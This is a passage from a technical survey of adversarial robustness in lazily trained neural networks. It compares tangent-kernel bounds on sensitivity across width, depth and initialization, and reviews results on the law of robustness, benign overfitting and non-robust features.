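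Pairing removes f₀ and its input gradient at every point, regardless of how little data there is or how early training stops. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pairing reduced test error in predicting Boston house prices. It also sped up training and improved generalization in a digit classifier outside the lazy regime, which had four hidden layers of 400 neurons. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, not robustness, so the benefit for robustness is inferred from the formula.

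Pairing leaves f_zero in place. The function f_zero depends on the labels and on a kernel that the random weights still determine, and it can be steep for other reasons, such as noise in the labels.

Pairing also takes a network outside the scope of Wang and colleagues' theorem, whose proof relies on a starting gradient of order √d. This helps to resolve an apparent conflict with *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019), in which Gao, Cai and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network with paired weights and a smooth activation has a robust solution near its starting weights. That solution fits the training inputs under every allowed perturbation. The proof assumes that the tangent kernel can express such a function. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, because they found no robust network in the lazy range.

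The two results are compatible, however. Gao and colleagues pair the weights and also let the distance from the start depend on the data and the attack budget, and in general their bounds grow exponentially with the input dimension. Wang and colleagues keep C₀ fixed as the dimension grows. A paired start can therefore have a robust solution nearby, but ordinary training on unperturbed data may not find it.

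## Bounds on width, depth and initialization for lazily trained deep networks

Most theorems about lazy training so far concern two-layer networks. For deeper networks, the known upper bounds on sensitivity seem to contradict each other. The bounds in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) and in a paper by Wu and colleagues grow with width, and both papers conclude that extra width tends to make outputs less stable. Zhu and colleagues' bound rises with width, then falls and levels off, and its dependence on depth varies with the initialization. Much of the conflict comes from comparing loose upper bounds on different quantities. Zhu and colleagues' proof also has a gap in the step that deals with training.

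### The two terms of Zhu and colleagues' bound

The theorem concerns the fully connected ReLU network with L weight matrices, width m, d inputs and o outputs. Every input has length 1. Let β₁, β and β_L be the standard deviations of the starting weights in the first, middle and output layers. Zhu and colleagues bound their perturbation stability P for random perturbations of length at most ε, and a larger value means a less robust network. Their Theorem 1 states that

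P/ε ≤ C · ( √(L³m²β₁²β_L²) · e^(−m/L³) + √(moβ₁²β_L²) ) · γ^(L−2), with γ = β/√(2/m)

where C is an unspecified constant.

The term √(moβ₁²β_L²) and the power of γ together describe the network before training. Up to a factor of √2, they follow from the path count given earlier. Each of the L − 2 middle layers multiplies a perturbation's mean squared length by mβ²/2, which equals γ². With He initialization, γ is 1, so a middle layer preserves this mean squared length.

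The term with the exponential is meant to bound how much the gradient changes as the weights move during training. It vanishes once the width is much larger than L³. For the three standard initializations, and with constants dropped, the theorem gives:

| Initialization | γ | Bound on P/ε |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/√2 | ( √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) · 2^(−(L−2)/2) |
| He | 1 | √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d) |
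| NTK | 1 | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 |

### Where the rise and fall with width comes from

In all three rows, width enters only through √m · e^(−m/L³). The logarithm of this expression has slope 1/(2m) − 1/L³, which is zero at

m = L³/2

The training term therefore peaks at a width of 32 for L = 4 and 500 for L = 10. Under NTK initialization with one output, its height at the peak is about 0.43 L³. Some values of the training term show how sharply it then drops, compared with a starting term of 1:

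| Width | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 429 |
| 1,024 | 0.00003 | 364 |
| 16,384 | practically 0 | 0.0003 |

Zhu and colleagues interpret the rise as the under-parameterized regime, where the network has fewer weights than there are training examples, and the fall as the over-parameterized regime. But the peak depends only on L, and the bound doesn't involve the number of training examples. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, ten classes and 60,000 training images. For this dataset, a network with L = 4 and width 32 has about 27,000 weights and is under-parameterized. A network with L = 10 and width 500 has about 2.4 million weights, or 40 per training image, so the bound is still rising well inside the over-parameterized regime.

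### The bounds that grow with width

Huang and colleagues bound the global Lipschitz constant of a network with independent Gaussian weights by the product of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors. For a Gaussian matrix that connects h_(j−1) neurons to h_j neurons, random matrix theory limits the expected stretching factor to (√h_(j−1) + √h_j) times the standard deviation σ_j. The expected Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

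Π (√h_(j−1) + √h_j) σ_j, multiplied over all layers

With NTK initialization, one output and a width much larger than d, the first layer contributes a factor of √2, each middle layer 2√2, and the output layer √m. Their product is 2^((3L−5)/2) √m, which grows exponentially with depth.

This theorem does not involve training. To apply it to trained networks, Huang and colleagues plot the weights of three layers in an adversarially trained image network and argue that they still look Gaussian. But weights with a Gaussian distribution need not be independent. Training can align the rows of a matrix, which raises its largest stretching factor without changing the distribution of individual weights. Their version for convolutional layers also violates the independence that the random-matrix result requires, because it applies the result to a large matrix that repeats the same few filter weights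 many times.

Wu and colleagues do allow for training. In their setting the first and last layers stay fixed, and each of the other weight matrices may move by at most R/√m from its start. Their Lemma 4.2 covers every network in this range and every point within ε of a given input. With high probability, the gradient of the loss there has length at most of order √(mH), where H is the number of hidden layers. The proof adds two parts: √(mH) for the starting network and

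(R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m ln m)

for the effect of moving the weights and the input. The lemma requires R/√m + ε to be smaller than a constant divided by H⁶(ln m)³, which makes the second part the smaller one.

Zhu and colleagues put the three results side by side for NTK initialization, writing L for H. With constants dropped and one output, their formulas give:

| Work | Quantity bounded | Bound | Value at m = 1,024, L = 4 |
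|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Average effect of a random perturbation after lazy training | √(L³m) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | Longest gradient near an input, with weights near their start | √(mL) | 64 |
| Huang and colleagues | Global Lipschitz constant before training | 2^((3L−5)/2) √m | 362 |

The value of 64 is too favourable to Wu and colleagues because it comes from the short formula √(mL), which holds only when m/(ln m)⁶ is at least L¹². For L = 4 and constants of 1, that takes a width of about 5 × 10¹⁶. At m = 1,024, the full expression, L²m^(1/3)√(ln m) + √(mL), is about 489.

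### Why the bounds disagree

All three are upper bounds, so a bound that grows with width does not prove that sensitivity grows. The path count from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' work shows that, under NTK initialization with one output, the root mean square length of the input gradient is √d at every width and depth, so typical sensitivity at initialization does not grow. For an MNIST image this length is 28, whereas the formula √(mL) with L = 4 rises from 64 at width 1,024 to 256 at width 16,384.

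The factor √m enters because a product of stretching factors does not account for direction. As the gradient is computed backwards from the output, it starts as the output layer's weight vector, which has length √m, and the middle layers preserve this length on average. The first weight matrix then maps a vector with m coordinates to one with only d coordinates. A random vector loses most of its length in this step, leaving about √d, while the matrix's largest stretching factor applies only to the few directions that keep their length. Huang and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with depth for the same reason, since each middle layer contributes 2√2 to the product but leaves a typical signal's length unchanged. For very wide random networks, Dirksen and colleagues showed that even the slope at the steepest point grows only like the square root of ln L.

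The comparison also mixes worst-case and random perturbations. By the earlier formula, a random perturbation of length ε in 784 dimensions has on average about 1/35 of the effect of the worst one. It changes the output by only about 1.8ε when the gradient has length 64, by about 10ε when the length is 362, and by 0.8ε in the starting network. Most of the apparent improvement from 64 to 1 therefore comes from comparing a worst-case figure with a random one. An attacker who follows the gradient of the starting network still changes its output by about 28ε.

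Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues prove that sensitivity near initialization cannot grow faster than √m, but they do not prove that it grows. Their measurements of adversarially trained image networks are separate evidence about width.

### Depth under He and LeCun initialization

Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth reduces robustness under He and NTK initialization, because the training term contains the factor √(L³). This conclusion holds only if the width is not much larger than L³. At width 1,024 under NTK initialization with one output, the training term is about 0.00003 for L = 4, 4 for L = 6, 98 for L = 8 and 364 for L = 10. At width 16,384, it is below 0.001 at all of these depths. Under He initialization, the remaining term is √(o/d), which does not depend on L. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect depth to reduce robustness in networks much wider than L³.

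Under LeCun initialization the bound shrinks by a factor of √2 with every layer, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth improves robustness exponentially. But before training, the output shrinks by the same factor as the gradient, so the deeper network is no harder to fool. Zhu and colleagues do note that this loss of signal makes deep networks with LeCun initialization hard to train, and they recommend a compromise between robustness and ease of training.

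The exponential gain cannot persist after successful training either. Because f(x) = ∇f(x) · x in a bias-free ReLU network, a trained network that outputs 1 for an input of length 1 must have a gradient of length at least 1 at that input, whatever the depth. A random perturbation then changes the output by at least about 0.8ε/√d on average. For a wide ten-layer network with one output, the LeCun bound is 0.06ε/√d with constants dropped, which is about 13 times smaller than this minimum. This ratio grows by a factor of √2 with each further layer, so multiplying the bound by a constant independent of depth cannot correct it.

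LeCun initialization also makes deep networks less lazy, through the effect of output scale that Chizat and colleagues described. A ten-layer LeCun network's initial output is 1/32 the size of the corresponding He network's, so its weights have to move further, relative to their size, to fit the same labels.

### How the proof treats training and small widths

The identity f(x) = ∇f(x) · x, which holds before and after training, can also be used to check the training term under the other initializations. If training changes the output at x by 1, it must therefore change the gradient at x by a vector of length at least 1. For MNIST images, this changes the effect of a random perturbation by at least 0.029ε on average. The training term is supposed to bound that change from above, but at m = 1,024 and L = 4 it is about a thousand times smaller. The training term therefore cannot be exponentially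 small for a wide network that has learned something.

The error is in the proof of Lemma 4, in the appendix. Zhu and colleagues assume that training moves each weight matrix by at most ω in spectral norm. They borrow lemmas from the convergence proof by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, which bound the change in the gradient by an amount δ that grows with ω. This bound fails with probability roughly e^(−m/L³ − ω²). Zhu and colleagues say they will determine ω later, but they never derive it from the training process. Instead, they solve for ω as a function of δ and integrate the failure probability over all δ from zero to infinity.

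Under NTK initialization, the formula for δ gives √(m/o) even when the weights do not move (ω = 0), and a smaller δ would require a negative ω². The borrowed lemmas do not bound the failure probability for these smaller values, so the sum has to use the trivial bound of 1 there. This adds √(m/o) to the final bound, or 32 for m = 1,024 and one output. The corrected bound therefore grows as √m, like the bounds it was supposed to improve on. The lemmas contain a free parameter, and another choice might give a better result, but the published proof does not provide one.

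The proof does not cover the widths at which the bound rises, either. Its conditions can all hold only if the width m is at least dL³, up to constants. With d = 784 and L = 4, that is about 50,000, while the bound peaks at a width of 32. The scaling in the borrowed formula suggests that d should be the number of outputs here. This makes the requirement much weaker, but with ten classes it is still 10L³ = 640, or 20 times the width at the peak. The bound's rise and fall with width therefore comes from applying the formula to networks for which nobody has proved it.

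The claim that width eventually stops mattering is better supported. The starting term does not depend on the width m under any of the three initializations. Because the tangent kernel converges to a fixed function in the lazy limit, a network that starts from an output of zero also learns a fixed function. That function's steepness depends on the labels and the training inputs, neither of which appears in the theorem.

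### Experiments on handwritten digits

Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST at 11 widths, the powers of two from 16 to 16,384, and at depths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They used stochastic gradient descent for 50 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001, reduced after the first 25 passes. The loss was cross-entropy, although the theory assumes squared error. In two networks trained for longer, loss and accuracy hardly changed between pass 50 and pass 200.

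They checked that training was lazy only in two-layer networks, by dividing the total movement of the weight matrices by the total size of the starting matrices. In a network with He initialization, this ratio stayed between about 0.4% and 0.7% throughout training. Across widths, it was at most about 4% and fell as the networks widened.

With He initialization, perturbation stability first rose and then fell with width at all five depths. It also increased with depth, whereas with LeCun initialization it decreased with depth. Runs with NTK initialization resembled those with He initialization except at depth 2. In convolutional networks with He initialization, the differences between depths were much larger. ResNet-34 had higher perturbation stability than the shallower ResNet-18, but the rise and fall with width was barely visible in these networks.

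The measured curves have the shape the formula predicts but differ from it in detail. For L = 2, the formula peaks at a width of 4, so the curve should fall from the narrowest network onwards, but the measured curve rises first. For L = 10 with He initialization, the formula peaks at about 15 with constants dropped, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured no values much above 1. An upper bound can be far above the measured values and still hold, but then the measurements do not confirm its peak. The paper does not compare the positions of the measured peaks with L³/2.

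Random variation in the starting weights could explain part of the rise. By Hanin and Nica's formula, the typical gradient norm of a ten-layer network is about half the root-mean-square norm at width 16, while the two are nearly equal at width 1,024. Typical values would therefore rise with width even before training, but this does not explain why they fall again.

The results for depth are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues did not divide their measure by the margin, so it depends on the scale of the outputs. A deep network with LeCun initialization can score well because its outputs stayed small or because it learned little. Comparing flip distances at similar accuracy would be more informative.

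### Very deep networks and the tangent kernel

In the lazy regime, increasing depth also causes the tangent kernel to lose information about which inputs are close together, even when the network is infinitely wide. St-Arnaud and colleagues summarize earlier work in which the resulting predictor cannot distinguish between inputs outside the training set.

A short calculation shows how this happens in a wide ReLU network whose weight variance preserves the signal's strength. Let θ_l be the angle between the signals of two inputs after l hidden layers. The formula for this angle given earlier simplifies, for small angles, to θ_(l+1) ≈ θ_l − θ_l²/(3π), so after many layers θ_l is about 3π/l. The tangent kernel K_l of a network with l weight matrices follows a similar recursion. In units where K_l(x, x) = l,

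K_(l+1)(x, x′) = (1 − θ_(l−1)/π) · K_l(x, x′) + cos θ_l

After many layers this is close to (1 − 3/l) · K_l + 1, and the solution approaches l/4. The kernel between any two different inputs is then a quarter of the kernel between an input and itself, however similar they are.

With such a kernel, the formula for the fully trained network, K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ Y, gives the same prediction for every new input:

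(sum of the training labels) / (n + 3)

where n is the number of training examples. This is nearly the average label. On the training inputs themselves, the network still reproduces each label exactly. It therefore resembles Bubeck and Sellke's spike function: an average gradient would make it look very robust, although it has learned nothing about new inputs.

For two inputs at an angle θ, the collapse sets in once the depth is well above 3π/θ. For inputs 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) apart, 3π/θ is about 94, so networks with ten layers are far from this limit for similar inputs.

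St-Arnaud and colleagues replied in 2025 that the collapse occurs because depth grows while the training set stays fixed and training runs forever. They proved that an infinitely wide ReLU network keeps a stable and informative output if its depth grows at a suitable rate with the number of training examples and training stops at a suitable time. The calculation above suggests why. In a larger training set, the nearest example to a new input tends to be closer, so 3π/θ is larger and near and distant examples remain distinguishable under a deeper kernel. Earlier results of this kind required data from a distribution with a density, whereas this theorem covers arbitrary data on a sphere.

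The theorem assumes that width grows much faster than depth, because otherwise the tangent kernel varies strongly between random initializations. It shows that a deep kernel can remain informative, but it does not bound the input gradient or the flip distance. How depth affects the robustness of a fully trained lazy network therefore remains open, even at infinite width.

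## Kernel models that fit noisy data exactly

If a lazily trained network starts from an output of zero and trains to convergence, it becomes a kernel model that fits every training label exactly, including any errors. Fitting those errors can make the function steep, whatever the starting weights were. The theorems below show when this happens. Most of them depend less on width than on label noise, input dimension and training time.

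### Spikes at noisy training points

Suppose n inputs lie evenly along the interval from 0 to 1, and each label is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are 1/n apart, and their noise differs by about 1.13σ on average. If we ignore the true function's slope, a function that fits both labels must reach a slope of about 1.13σn between them. With σ = 0.3, that slope is 3.4 for ten examples and 135 for 400. If the true function is sin(2πx), its slope never exceeds 6.3. More data therefore make an exact fit steeper, although they would help a method that averages out the noise.

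Hou and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons on ten noisy points of this kind. Partway through training, the network's output was a smooth curve close to the true function. By the end, it had sharp peaks at the noisy training points.

Points are farther apart in high dimensions. Two random points on the unit sphere are about √2 apart, so a function can change from −1 to 1 between them with a slope of only about 1.4. Bubeck and Sellke fit arbitrary labels with a bounded slope by placing one smooth bump at each of the n training points, which takes n(d + 1) parameters in d dimensions. An exact fit in high dimensions can therefore be smooth, but only if the model has enough parameters and training finds the smooth solution.

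### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness states how many parameters are necessary. Consider a family of functions with p parameters, inputs of length about 1, and labels with noise variance σ². With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at least ε below σ² has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(ε/σ) √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the labels at all.

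The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a function with Lipschitz constant Λ deviates from its average by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cΛ²)), for some constant c. Suppose the labels are random signs. A fixed function with a small Λ cannot be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/Λ²). A family with p parameters of moderate size contains roughly e^p substantially different functions. One of them can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/Λ², which rearranges to the law. Von Berg and colleagues point out that isoperimetry improves on the general bound for bounded functions only when Λ is below about √d, which in the law corresponds to having more parameters than examples. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other input distributions.

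A two-layer network of width m has about md parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/m). Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured this bound for weights of any size, but Bubeck and Sellke's proof assumes a limit on their size. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU neuron creates a crease along a hyperplane, and creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A bound on the network's slope therefore limits the sharpness of every crease, however large the weights are. Bubeck and Sellke gave an example of a three-layer network with very large weights that violates the law of robustness.

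For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million parameters, or 50,000 neurons in a two-layer network. These figures are only a rough guide, because the images do not vary independently in all 3,072 directions and few of the labels are wrong. The law also only bounds the steepest slope from below, so it shows that a large model is necessary for a smooth fit, but not that training one produces a smooth function.

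### Average slopes in random features and tangent models

For kernel models, Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, proved lower bounds on the Sobolev seminorm S(f), the root mean square slope. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere. The model is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, f(x) = Σ c_i K(x_i, x), which includes the interpolant that training reaches from a zero start. Let E* be the smallest test error that any predictor can achieve, which equals the noise variance, and let E be the model's training error. Up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability,

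S(f) ≥ (E* − E) · R

where R depends on the model:

| Model | R | Scaling assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide random features or tangent kernel | √n | n and d grow together, with n/d below 1 |
| Random features with m neurons | √n | m proportional to d |
| Tangent model with m neurons | √(n/m) | m proportional to d and at most of order n |

The activation must also meet technical conditions, which the ReLU does. For random features, Dohmatob proved that the ReLU interpolant attains the √n rate at infinite width. It also attains this rate at finite width when n, d and m grow in proportion, except at n = m, where the interpolant is even steeper.

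A linear model shows where √n comes from. If d is much larger than n, random unit inputs are almost perpendicular. The shortest weight vector that fits labels of ±1 is then close to Σ y_i x_i, whose length is about √n. At a training input where the output is 1, a perturbation of length about 1/√n is enough to bring the output to zero.

The finite-width bounds have the same order as the law of robustness, with p = m for random features and p = md for tangent models. But they apply to the average slope instead of the steepest one, so they rule out the narrow-spike functions described earlier, which fit every label with an average slope close to zero. Dohmatob's bound is still informative at infinite width, whereas the law's bound, √(nd/p), goes to zero as p grows.

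The bound √(n/m) shrinks as tangent models widen, but the models do not necessarily become smooth, because the infinitely wide tangent kernel has a bound of √n. The finite-width bound is therefore probably loose for activations such as the ReLU.

### Why the activation matters

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, examined whether models with enough parameters are robust. They measured sensitivity at a new input as the length of the gradient times the length of the input. With labels of order 1, a robust model has a sensitivity of order 1.

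A theorem for random features models shows that adding neurons does not help robustness. It requires noisy labels, a smooth activation, a width well above both n and d, and n well below d^1.5. The activation's slope, averaged over a standard normal input, must also be nonzero, as it is for tanh and smoothed versions of the ReLU. Under these conditions, the sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however wide the model is. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/6) is only about 6, so the guaranteed effect is modest at practical sizes.

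Tangent models can do better if the activation is even, meaning that φ(−u) = φ(u). Bombari and colleagues trained only the first layer of a two-layer model, from paired weights that make the starting output zero. When the width m is at least of order n and at most of order d, the sensitivity is at most of order

log m · √(nd/p)

This matches the law of robustness up to the logarithm, so the model is robust once m is sufficiently larger than n. But m cannot exceed the order of d, so the result covers only datasets where the number of examples is at most a constant times the number of input coordinates. For comparison, CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training examples as input coordinates.

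A calculation for infinitely wide networks shows why the activation matters. On the unit sphere, the kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, so K(x, x′) = κ(x · x′) for some function κ. The gradient of the model is

Σ c_i κ′(x_i · x) x_i

In high dimensions, x_i · x is usually about 1/√d. If κ′(0) is not zero, the factors κ′(x_i · x) are therefore nearly equal, and the gradient is close to κ′(0) Σ c_i x_i. Noisy labels give coefficients c_i of order 1, so this sum has length of order √n. With an even activation, κ is also even and κ′(0) is zero. The factors are then about 1/√d, which reduces the gradient to order √(n/d).

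Bombari and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data with 1,000 input coordinates and between 400 and 1,600 examples. As the number of neurons grew, the sensitivity of random-feature models levelled off with the tanh activation but kept falling with u². In tangent models, the tanh plateau was about ten times higher than the values for u². The difference between the activations was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

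But a small gradient does not necessarily make a classifier harder to fool, because its output may be small too. If the labels are pure noise, the tangent model's output at a new input is typically of order √(n/d) when κ′(0) is nonzero, and of order √n/d with an even activation. In both cases the gradient is about √d times larger than the output, so the first-order flip distance is about 1/√d of the input's length. Without biases, a model with an even activation gives x and −x the same output, so it cannot learn a linear function.

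### Overfitting that is harmless without an attack

In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly, yet its error on new inputs approaches the best possible as the data increase. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the model's error under adversarial attack can meanwhile grow without limit.

Their main results concern linear regression in which the inputs vary slightly in many directions. Suppose there are 1,000 examples whose labels have noise variance 1, and the inputs vary in a few important directions and 100,000 minor ones, each with variance 0.001. The minor components of an input have a squared length of about 100 and are nearly perpendicular to those of the other inputs. The model can therefore fit each label's noise by adding a small multiple of that input's minor components to its weights.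 Over all 1,000 examples, the added weights have a squared length of about 10.

On a new input, these weights cause a mean squared error of only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, but an attacker can move the input in the direction of the weight vector. A perturbation of length 1, about a tenth of the length of the minor components, changes the output by √10 ≈ 3.2. In general, Hao and Zhang's lower bound on the squared length of the fitted weights is of order nσ² divided by the total variance of the minor directions.

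This effect requires noise, because without it the interpolant's weight vector is a projection of the true one and cannot be longer. Hao and Zhang cite earlier work by Donhauser and colleagues on weaker forms of vulnerability that can occur in high-dimensional regression without noise. Under some further conditions, a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, does not resolve the conflict. Whatever the penalty's strength, either the error under attack diverges or the ordinary error becomes much larger than the interpolant's.

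Hao and Zhang proved a similar result for a two-layer ReLU tangent model. The width must be much larger than the square of the input dimension, which must exceed the number of examples, n. They illustrate this with an input dimension of n² and a width of e^n. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions effectively reduce the tangent model to a linear one, so the result adds little about nonlinear kernels.

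### A lower bound for every interpolating method

The results so far concern specific models, but Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, bounded the error of every method that fits the labels closely, including neural networks of any architecture. They assumed a fixed input dimension d, inputs spread over a unit cube, and Gaussian noise. The attacker may move a test input by a distance r, and the error is the squared difference between the model's output at the moved input and the true value at the original input.

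If the true function has smoothness β, the best possible method has a worst-case error of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the attack, and the second is the usual error from limited data. A method that comes within δ of every training label has an additional term, which is the average over test inputs of

max (|ξ_i| − δ)₊²

where ξ_i is the noise in label i, the subscript + replaces negative values by zero, and the maximum runs over the training points within distance r. The attacker can move the input onto the noisiest training point within reach, where the model reproduces all but δ of the noise.

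Roughly nr^d training points are within reach. If δ is at most a constant times σ, the extra term is of order nr^d when nr^d is small. Once nr^d is of order 1, the error no longer converges to zero. When nr^d exceeds a constant times log n, the error grows like log(nr^d), so a model that always outputs zero does better. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. If δ is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), the extra term is negligible.

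Simulations in one dimension show how little the function needs to change. Peng and Yang fitted 80 noisy examples of x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2 and recorded the median error over 100 repetitions:

| Method | No attack | Attack with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same curve, moved to within 0.3 of each label at the training points only | 0.072 | 0.489 |
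| Interpolation with a singular kernel | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| ReLU network with the smallest weights that fit every label | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Points are further apart in higher dimensions, so the threshold is harder for the attacker to reach. With 50,000 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.00002 in one dimension and 0.34 in ten. For CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 coordinates and pixel changes of 0.03, nr^d is practically zero. This mechanism can therefore explain the vulnerability of image classifiers only if the images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

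### Early stopping and the tangent kernel

Hou and colleagues analysed the same kind of error for wide ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, paired starting weights and ordinary training by gradient flow. They first identified the functions that the tangent kernel can represent. A Sobolev space of smoothness s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable, and a formula based on Fourier transforms extends the definition to fractional s. On the unit cube, the ReLU tangent kernel's function space is the Sobolev space with

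s = (d + 1)/2

and the two norms agree up to constant factors. This holds at every fixed depth, so depth can affect the constants in the theorems but not the rates.

Training to convergence selects the smallest-norm function that fits every label, but this function can still have spikes. A bump of height 1 and radius h has derivatives of order s of size about h^(−s) over a volume of about h^d, so its squared norm is about h^(d − 2s). When s = (d + 1)/2, this is 1/h in any dimension. Narrow spikes therefore have a large but finite norm, and fitting noisy labels requires them when the inputs are close together.

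Stopping early avoids the problem. If the true function has smoothness s greater than d/2, Hou and colleagues stop training at

t* = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d))

The error under attack is then at most of order r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)). No method can improve this rate by more than a constant factor over functions of this smoothness. The stopping time does not depend on the attack budget r, but it depends on s, which is usually unknown. For a related kernel estimator that is not a neural network, the paper gives a procedure that adapts to an unknown s, with an error bound that is larger by logarithmic factors.

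If training continues until the network fits every label, and nr^d goes to infinity, the error under attack is at least of order log(nr^d). Roughly nr^d training points lie within reach of an attack on a test input. The Gaussian noise in their labels has a range of order σ√(log(nr^d)), which the interpolant has to span. Squaring this range gives the logarithm in the bound. The argument uses only the exact fit and the Gaussian noise, so it would apply to an interpolating network of any width.

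The same bound already holds at every time after n^(1 + 6/d). Training fits the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues last. Hou and colleagues showed that the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs, so this distance determines how long training takes to fit all the noise. With 1,000 examples, d = 10, s = 5.5 and constants set to 1, the recommended stopping time is about 37, while the theorem guarantees harm after about 63,000. The theorem does not establish when the error begins to rise between these times.

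A model can also have a small ordinary error and still fail under attack. Haas and colleagues showed that adding a very narrow spike to the tangent kernel produces an interpolant whose ordinary error goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Hou and colleagues later proved that this interpolant's error under attack still grows at least as fast as log(nr^d).

They computed the kernel predictor's error over time for noisy sine data in one dimension, synthetic data in five dimensions, and a medical dataset for predicting diabetes progression from ten measurements. All the curves fell at first and then rose. The error rose sharply in one dimension but levelled off at a high value on the other data. The curves without an attack were also U-shaped, so part of the rise is ordinary overfitting. In five dimensions, even with 400 examples and r = 0.05, nr^d is only about 0.0001, far below the range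 of the lower bound.

Hou and colleagues also tried to repair the overfitted predictor by evaluating it at randomly perturbed inputs, discarding extreme outputs and averaging the rest. This kept the error stable on one-dimensional data but worked poorly on the other data.

### What depends on width

The theorems can be sorted by what each one requires:

| Result | Label noise | Data and dimension | Training | Role of width |
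|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of robustness | Required | Bound grows with nd | Error below the noise level | More parameters weaken the bound |
| Dohmatob, infinite width | Required | n below d | Error below the noise level | None |
| Bombari and colleagues, random features | Required | n well below d^1.5 | To the end | None once m is well above n and d |
| Bombari and colleagues, even tangent model | Not required | n at most of order d | To the end | Sensitivity falls as √(n/m), up to a logarithm |
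| Hao and Zhang, tangent model | Required | d above n, with many low-variance directions | To the end | Must be far above d² |
| Peng and Yang | Required | Depends on nr^d, with d fixed | Within δ of every label | None |
| Hou and colleagues, late training | Required | nr^d must grow, with d fixed | Beyond n^(1 + 6/d) | Only needs to keep training lazy |

Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping can also avoid the law of robustness, because the law applies only once the training error is below the noise level. The setting with unlimited data described earlier has no noise to fit, and none of the models trained in it was steeper than its target.

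Width has its clearest effect near the point where a model can just barely fit every label. For random features this happens at n = m, where Dohmatob proved that the interpolant's Sobolev seminorm grows faster than √n. In experiments with tangent models of width m = 40 on inputs with d = 50 coordinates, the seminorm peaked near n = md = 2,000. With tanh activation, it also peaked near n = m. Test error peaked at the same places, and noisier labels made the peaks higher. A ridge penalty removed them.

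For a dataset with the size and dimension of CIFAR-10, a tangent model with one output reaches n = md at a width of about 16. Practical networks are far wider, so this peak is unlikely to explain their vulnerability.

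## Robust and non-robust features in the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

Noisy labels can make a kernel model steep, and so can genuine patterns in the data that help predict the label but that a small perturbation reverses. With the tangent kernel, one can split a lazily trained network's prediction into separate patterns and attack each one separately.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

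*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples largely exploit such patterns. It defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker can change every x within the budget.

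The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a small example. One input coordinate, x₀, equals the label y 90% of the time. Each of d further coordinates is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 10y/√d. For d = 3,072 this mean is only ±0.18, so a single coordinate is almost useless, but the average of all d has the right sign almost always. An attacker who shifts each coordinate by 20/√d, or 0.36, can reverse the sign of the average but not that of x₀. A classifier trained only for accuracy will still rely on the average.

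To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinarily trained network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. Yet when the new classes were chosen at random, a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy was 43.7% when a fixed rule changed each class to another, so that learning from the visible content would produce wrong answers on the test images. Training on the original images gave 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%.

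The experiment is strong evidence that perturbations can carry information about the classes, but it does not show that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features only in supervised classification. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether robust and non-robust features are separate, and argues that the non-robust ones rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones.

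### One feature for each eigenvector

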